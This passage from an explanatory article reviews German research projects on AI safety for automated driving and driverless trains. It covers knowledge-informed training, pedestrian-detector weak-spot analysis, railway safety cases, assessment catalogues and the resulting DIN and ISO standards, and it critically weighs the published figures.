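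Schlauch and colleagues emphasise that their method with half the recordings beats the original CoverNet with all of them (an error of 4.30 metres against 4.77), but the probabilistic version without map knowledge also does, at 4.61. The probabilistic versions also have twice as many parameters and were trained for 2,000 passes through the data instead of 20. The last two rows show the effect of the knowledge itself, which reduced the error by 3% with all the recordings, 7% with half and 9% with a tenth. These are averages of three runs without a stated spread, so the 3% could be partly luck. The growing benefit as data become scarce is more convincing, and so is the rise in the road score from 0.82 to 0.91 with a tenth of the recordings.

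The version with the best road score was never the most accurate. Schlauch and colleagues suspect that it follows the rule too strictly. Real vehicles in the data stay on the road, but the label is whichever of the 415 paths is closest to the vehicle's real path. This closest path may cut a corner, which breaks the rule even though the vehicle followed it.

A follow-up, *Informed Spectral Normalized Gaussian Processes for Trajectory Prediction* (2024), sets out three conditions for using the approach. The knowledge must be closely related to the task, and engineers must be able to express it in terms of the outputs to be predicted and estimate the distribution of the parameters after the first stage. A road map is easy to express in terms of those outputs, but a paragraph of traffic law is hard. *Uncertainty-Aware Trajectory Prediction via Rule-Regularized Heteroscedastic Deep Classification*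 (2025) describes one way to do it for written rules. A large language model turns the rule into a short program, experts test the program on a sample scene, and the program then labels each candidate path as compliant or not.

### Traffic signs from a template

IAIS tried a simpler method in *Informed Pre-Training on Prior Knowledge* (2022), in which von Rueden, Houben and colleagues trained a network on clean drawings of traffic signs before showing it any photographs. Fraunhofer's record of the paper does not list a project, so the work may not be a KI Wissen result, but Schlauch and colleagues cite it as a similar approach.

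The task was to sort photographs from a German benchmark into 43 types of sign. The researchers made 100 variants of one official-looking template per type by shifting, scaling and slightly rotating it. They trained AlexNet, a well-known image network from 2012, until it had practically memorised these variants, then trained it on the photographs as usual. They compared it with the same network started from random parameters, and repeated the experiment ten times.

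| Training photographs | Random start | Templates first | ImageNet first | ImageNet, then templates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 74 | 16.6% | 24.5% | 28.5% | 41.7% |
| 592 | 65.0% | 76.0% | 76.3% | 85.5% |
| 4,710 | 59.0% | 67.9% | 62.3% | 74.4% |
| 37,890 | 94.8% | 95.5% | 96.9% | 97.3% |

The figures are the percentages of test photographs the network classified correctly. Pre-training on templates raised accuracy by 8 to 11 percentage points for the three smaller sets. With all the photographs, the gain was under one point, about the size of the variation between runs. Pre-training on the same number of real photographs, altered in the same way, helped little or lowered accuracy on the smaller sets, so extra training alone doesn't explain the improvement.

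ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs that developers commonly use for pre-training, did about as well as the templates or better in three of the four cases. Templates can still help developers who can use ImageNet, because the two work well together. Von Rueden and colleagues found that ImageNet mainly improves the network's early layers, which respond to edges and textures, while templates improve the later ones, which respond to more meaningful features.

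The network also did worse with 4,710 photographs than with 592. The larger set contained fewer distinct scenes because it consisted of about 157 sequences of 30 pictures, each of a single sign, while the pictures in the smaller set were chosen individually.

With plentiful training data, the benefit was clearest when the test images came from a different source. In a second experiment, a network trained on one collection of handwritten digits was tested on another. Adding templates of the digits raised its accuracy from 71.9% to 76.4%, even with the full training set. Driving functions often face such shifts, for example in a new country or an unusual winter, but recognising digits is very different from interpreting a road scene.

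### Getting knowledge out of a network

Knowledge extraction works in the opposite direction. Wörmann and colleagues divide its methods into symbolic explanations, such as rules, and visual ones. A saliency map, a typical visual explanation, colours the pixels that most influenced an output, often by calculating how much the output would change if each pixel changed slightly. If the map for a detected pedestrian highlights the zebra crossing instead of the person, the detector may miss people who cross elsewhere.

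Engineers can extract rules from a neural network that decides lane changes by recording many of its decisions and fitting a short list of conditions to them, such as "change lanes if the gap behind exceeds 20 metres". They can then compare the 20 metres with the distance that braking requires. But a short list only approximates the network, and if it reproduces 95% of the decisions, the dangerous ones may be among the other 5%.

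fortiss worked on separating features such as shape, colour and orientation inside the network, so that an engineer could see, for instance, whether a detection depends on the colour of a coat. fortiss' *Case study KI Wissen* credits the project with showing that added knowledge "significantly improves" safety, data efficiency and interpretability, but provides no figures.

### Checking a decision against physics and law

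Knowledge conformity is a plausibility check on what the model decides. Dominik Grundt of the German Aerospace Center, another partner, presented the example of a car about to pass an obstacle. A monitor checks the decision to start, using physical and legal knowledge.

The physical part could check whether there is enough room to pass. Suppose, with invented numbers, that passing takes 6 seconds. The car covers 60 metres at 10 metres per second, and an oncoming car covers 84 metres at 14 metres per second. The monitor should reject the manoeuvre if the oncoming car is closer than 144 metres plus a margin, however confident the network is. This check fails if the sensors have not detected the oncoming car. The legal part has the same difficulty with deer and solid lines as the penalty in training.

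According to *KI Wissen*, e:fs TechHub's final report, the firm's engineers used their causal model to look for the causes of a driving AI's wrong decisions and evaluated the method on lane changes on multi-lane roads.

IAIS had worked with Volkswagen on a check for perception, with other funding. In *Plants Don't Walk on the Street*, Adilova, Schulz and colleagues (2021) wrote common-sense rules about street scenes and used them to correct a network that assigns a category to every pixel. One rule is roughly that an object standing on a pavement near a traffic light is a pedestrian. Because such an object could also be a dog, the researchers used probabilistic soft logic, in which statements can be partly true and rules have weights.

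Suppose "stands on the pavement" has a truth value of 0.9 and "is near a traffic light" 0.8. In this logic, their combination has the value 0.9 + 0.8 − 1 = 0.7. If the current value for "is a pedestrian" is only 0.3, the rule falls short by 0.4. The penalty is the square of this shortfall times the rule's weight, here 0.246, which gives about 0.04. The program then looks for values that keep the total penalty across all rules low, starting from the network's predictions.

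The program learned a weight for each rule from labelled images, which exposed some bad ones. For example, the rule that an object near a traffic sign is probably a pedestrian received a weight of almost zero. The simple penalty with a single fixed λ lacks this safeguard against false rules.

Adilova and colleagues then added artificial glare, fog, frost and snow to the test images. The network's scores fell sharply as the disturbance grew, while the rules' scores barely changed. Combining the two gave better results than the network alone. Some of the rules' stability was misleading, because glare and snow add white to the image. White is one of the colours the rules use to recognise traffic signs, so the added white raised the rules' confidence in signs.

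The test also favored the rules. The object outlines came from the correct labels and stayed perfect even in the thickest fog, so the program only had to classify each object as a pedestrian, a sign or a traffic light. In a real car, the outlines would have to come from sensors, which also work less well in fog. The test images contained about 20 pedestrians, compared with 2,000 signs, and the researchers had deliberately chosen a small network with limited performance.

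## After the projects: standards, successors and the Lamarr Institute

The Lamarr Institute for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence started on 1 July 2022, the day after KI Absicherung ended. It grew out of ML2R, a competence centre for machine learning, not out of KI Absicherung. According to TU Dortmund University, the four partners had been pooling their expertise since 2018, before either driving project began.

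### The Lamarr Institute and its links to the projects

The Lamarr Institute's partners are TU Dortmund, the University of Bonn and two Fraunhofer institutes, IAIS and the logistics institute IML. It receives permanent funding from the federal research ministry and the state of North Rhine-Westphalia. Its *ELLIS Approves New AI Unit in NRW* (2026) lists the same partners and funders four years later.

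The documented links between the Lamarr Institute and the two projects are people and papers. Lamarr ran neither project, since KI Absicherung ended before the institute existed and the partner in KI Wissen was IAIS. Stefan Wrobel, the director of IAIS, became one of Lamarr's four directors. Maram Akila, a co-author of the ScrutinAI study in KI Absicherung, and Sujan Gannamaneni have both published with joint IAIS and Lamarr affiliations. Their 2025 paper on weak spots in vision models, described below, cites Burton and colleagues' chapter on the safety case.

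Other similarities are weaker evidence of a link to the projects. The Lamarr Institute's outline *Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* describes a long-term goal of certification driven entirely by metadata, with tests that depend on the characteristics of the learning method. It also suggests that expert knowledge or simulation results can help make AI systems verifiable. Either idea would have fitted into KI Absicherung and KI Wissen, but the outline mentions neither project.

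Lamarr's guiding idea is "Triangular AI", which combines data with knowledge and context. This seems very similar to KI Wissen's approach, but both programmes may simply have drawn on the earlier IAIS research on informed learning.

### From pedestrian detectors to a general AI assessment

IAIS was also working on a way to assess AI outside the car industry. *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Poretschkin, Schmitz et al., 2023) sets out an assessment catalogue for developers and auditors that covers fairness, autonomy and control, transparency, reliability, safety and security, and data protection. Two of its ten authors, Mock and Akila, had worked on ScrutinAI, and two others, Rosenzweig and Adilova, had led driving experiments with other funding. The German edition appeared in July 2021, when KI Absicherung still had a year to run, so IAIS developed the catalogue alongside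 the project, not as one of its results.

An assessor starts by asking how much protection the application needs in each of the six dimensions, and then works through the risks in that dimension. For a pedestrian detector and the risk of poor robustness, the steps might look like this, with invented figures:

| Step | Example |
|---|---|
| Protection requirement | A missed pedestrian could die, so the requirement is high. |
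| Risk and objective | Image noise could hide people. The detector should find them anyway. |
| Criterion | At a stated level of noise, the detection rate falls by at most 2 percentage points. |
| Measures | Developers add noisy training images, use a robust training method, install a second sensor and monitor image quality during driving. |
| Overall assessment | The rate falls by 1.5 points in a test, so the detector meets the criterion. |

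The four measures in the example match the catalogue's four groups: data, the AI component, its embedding in a larger system, and operation. The assessor then summarises the risks within each dimension and finally weighs the dimensions together.

The order resembles that of the safety argument in KI Absicherung, which also went from a hazard to a testable requirement and then to evidence. A developer of software for job applications can follow the same steps. But Poretschkin and colleagues stress that quality criteria depend heavily on where people use the AI. Someone still has to decide whether 2 percentage points is the right limit, which is often the hardest step.

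ZERTIFIZIERTE KI ("certified AI"), a flagship project of North Rhine-Westphalia, supported the development of tools for such assessments. According to Fraunhofer's *Designing Trustworthy and Transparent AI Systems Using Assessment Tools* (2023), the tools use criteria from the catalogue. In the medical example, testers use one of the tools, ScrutinAI, to check whether a network that looks for abnormalities in CT scans detects some types less well than others.

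The tool that found poorly detected pedestrians can be reused in much the same way to sort abnormalities missed in CT scans. Fraunhofer gives no detection rates for the CT network, so the example shows that the tool can be used on medical images but offers little evidence of how much it improves detection.

### safe.trAIn: the method moves to the railways

The federal economics ministry and the European Union funded safe.trAIn, which ran from January 2022 to March 2025. Its partners wanted to help make regional trains with no staff on board possible. A driverless train has to recognise people and obstacles on open track, as a self-driving car does on a street, but railway rules are stricter and its sensors have to cover longer distances.

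In *safe.trAIn*, Weiß, Drabek and colleagues describe what IAIS and its sister institute Fraunhofer IKS contributed. They write that experience in describing an operational design domain came from KI Absicherung, as did the overall procedure, in which engineers develop that description, the network, the safety case and the tests together. The partners again drew their safety arguments in Goal Structuring Notation, and IAIS brought ScrutinAI.

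Much of the rest was new. Fraunhofer built a classification of railway operating conditions, and software to edit it and compare it with the labels in a dataset. IKS developed a method called PROWL to spot unfamiliar objects, which Valeo's autoencoder had failed to do.

PROWL needs only five to ten example images of each kind of object that belongs on the railway line. A large pre-trained network turns these into a typical pattern for each kind. The program then compares every pixel of a new image with the patterns and marks it as unknown if none is similar enough. In examples from a railway test site, it marked a car and a shopping trolley on the track, but the researchers had generated the images with these foreign objects because real ones were scarce. PROWL also marked a small signal between the tracks because signals of that kind were not on its list, which would be a practical problem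 if trains braked for every such signal.

### What the railway safety case lacked

The ScrutinAI test in safe.trAIn ran an interim version of the project's person detector on RailSem19, a public collection of railway scenes. The detector found 849 of 4,995 people, or 17%, and raised 69 false alarms.

How bad this is depends on which people the detector has to find. The analysts assumed that it should not miss anyone 36 pixels tall, but could miss people under 30 pixels. Weiß and colleagues point out that small or distant people can matter for safety too, so safety and AI specialists have to agree on the limit. The detector also missed some people standing right beside others it had found, and several in crowded streets. Some false alarms came from railway equipment.

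One suggestion was to exclude inner-city areas from the operational design domain. This would be acceptable if the train stayed out of cities or another safeguard covered those areas. But regional trains tend to stop in city centres, so the exclusion would remove a large part of the system's task.

The team also turned the inspection into a score, calculated by dividing the hours that analysts spent searching with ScrutinAI by the hours they were expected to need. The score drops to 0 as soon as they find an unacceptable weakness. The detector scored 0. A score of 1 would have meant only that someone had searched for the planned time without finding such a weakness.

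The Fraunhofer researchers drew up example safety cases for two components, a track detector and one that combines sensor data, and asked how much each metric contributed to the argument. They could answer only qualitatively, because nobody had defined thresholds for the metrics. They also found no established way to decide how many metrics are enough. Three years earlier, when engineers could measure far less, Burton and colleagues had given an illustrative target for their pedestrian detector, which was for a different kind of vehicle.

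### Finding weak spots in real photographs

Real photographs rarely come with the metadata that simulated street scenes provide. Gannamaneni, Rao and colleagues (2025) used a second AI model to supply this metadata in *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions*. safe.trAIn funded the work, and Mock and Akila were among the five authors.

The researchers cut each pedestrian out of the image and used CLIP, a model that matches images with text, to choose the better description for the cutout from pairs such as "young" and "adult". A search program then ranked all groups defined by one or two properties, using their size and how often the tested network failed on them.

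CLIP makes mistakes, and these usually hide a weakness by mixing the groups. Suppose a detector misses 20% of people in dark clothing and 5% of everyone else (all figures in this example are invented). If 70% of the "dark" labels and 90% of the others are correct, the apparent miss rates are 15.5% and 6.5%. The researchers correct for this with

true rate = (a·q − b·(1 − p)) / (p + q − 1),

where a and b are the apparent miss rates in the labelled group and among everyone else, and p and q are the shares of correct labels. Here the formula gives (15.5 × 0.9 − 6.5 × 0.3) / 0.6, which is 20% again. To estimate p and q, people checked 60 images for each label.

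The correction assumes that CLIP's mistakes are unrelated to the detector's. On real streets, someone standing in deep shade may confuse both.

Gannamaneni and colleagues first tried the method on CelebA, a collection of 202,599 celebrity portraits with reliable labels. The tested network had to recognise the person in each picture as a person, and it often failed when the person wore a hat. For women in hats, the true error rate was 69%. The estimate from CLIP's labels alone was 38%, and the correction raised it to 61%. The seven worst groups found by the method included all six of the worst groups found in a search with perfect labels.

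They then tested three networks on pedestrians, leaving out very small figures:

| Network and images | Average miss rate | Worst group | People in group | Corrected miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN, BDD100k | 5.7% | Sharp image, partly hidden | 319 | 22.1% |
| SETR, Cityscapes | 1.5% | Adult, dark skin | 690 | 10.5% |
| Panoptic FCN, RailSem19 | 64.4% | Young, dark skin | 173 | 100% |

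The Cityscapes result is worrying even without the correction. The corrected miss rate for the 997 people labelled "dark skin" was 5.9%. Working backwards through the formula gives an uncorrected rate of a little under 4%, still more than twice the average. But only 55% of those labels were right, and if CLIP tends to give this label to people in shadow, the higher miss rate may be due to poor light. The test images also included the training set, so the network would probably miss more people on unfamiliar streets.

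The other two corrected rates are less reliable. On BDD100k, only 48% of the "sharp" labels and 71% of the "blurry" ones were correct. The denominator in the formula is therefore 0.19, so a small error in the inputs grows about fivefold. On RailSem19, the published gap between the worst group and the average is 46 percentage points. Adding that to 64.4% gives about 110%, which is impossible for a miss rate, so the researchers presumably capped the result at 100%. The method is therefore better for finding groups that need a closer look than for estimating how often a network fails on them.

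Like ScrutinAI, it also finds weaknesses only along the dimensions someone has listed. Three competing methods in the study work without a list and can discover unexpected groups, but people struggle to say what the images in a group have in common. One of these methods put 64% of all the network's errors on CelebA into its top group, which gives a developer little idea of what new data to collect.

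Other researchers are working on the same problem. *GH-ESD* (2025), a paper on finding weak groups in tasks such as object detection, cites the IAIS method. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) examines whether methods based on models like CLIP also work on military images, which differ from most of the images those models were trained on.

### Published standards

The partners in KI Absicherung had wanted to influence standards, and the clearest documented example is in the railway sector. In 2025, the railway project safe.trAIn led to two specifications under the German standards bodies DIN and DKE. DIN DKE SPEC 99002 defines terms for AI in railway applications, and DIN DKE SPEC 99004 explains how to specify an operational design domain for rail. Fraunhofer initiated and chaired the work on the second specification, which grew from the safe.trAIn classification. Fraunhofer had developed that classification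 using a process based partly on experience from KI Absicherung.

The partners also planned a third specification on how AI, safety and railway experts should choose metrics for safety-critical AI, but dropped it because some important participants lacked the resources and other topics took priority. It would have addressed part of the problem that left the railway safety case without a verdict.

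In 2024, ISO published ISO/PAS 8800, which covers safety and AI in road vehicles. Gannamaneni and colleagues cite it as one of several documents that emphasise complete, high-quality data, which most of them tie to the operational design domain. KI Absicherung had taken the same approach, but so had guidance for aviation and earlier work on automated cars. It is still unknown whether any of the project's text or staff reached the ISO committee, and the shared approach is not enough to tell.

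It is also unclear whether the project influenced ASAM, an association that develops technical standards for the car industry. ASAM has since published OpenODD, a standard for describing operational design domains in machine-readable form. KI Absicherung had produced a machine-readable catalogue of street scenes, but safe.trAIn's final report mentions OpenODD only as work done elsewhere.

### Safe AI Engineering, 2025 to 2028

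The direct successor to KI Absicherung runs from March 2025 to February 2028. Fraunhofer IKS's *Safe AI Engineering* describes it as building on the earlier project's results. Both projects belong to the same VDA initiative and use pedestrian detection as their example. DLR's *Safe AI Engineering* gives a total budget of €34.5 million, half of it public money, and lists the technology firm DXC Luxoft and DLR (the German Aerospace Center) as coordinators.

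IKS takes part and jointly leads the work on a formal basis for the safety argument. It is less clear whether IAIS is involved, because the partner list names only the Fraunhofer-Gesellschaft as a whole. The list has 23 names for 24 partners, perhaps because a second Fraunhofer institute is counted separately or because a name was left out.

The consortium includes two organisations that the earlier one lacked, Mercedes-Benz and TÜV AI.Lab. TÜV AI.Lab belongs to Germany's TÜV inspection organisations and brings experience of certification. The federal road research institute, a partner in KI Wissen, is also a member.

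The partners will test their method in three use cases, which progress from static scenes to complex moving traffic. They also want the safety argument to cover a network's whole life, including monitoring after the car is on the road.

Fraunhofer IKS is returning to the safety contract as well. Its researchers want to write the safety requirements as contracts, show that each component fulfils them, and measure how far it does so. This measurement could help answer the KI Absicherung partners' question of what a guarantee means for a DNN, provided that someone also decides what degree of fulfilment is enough. As of December 2026, the project has more than a year left.
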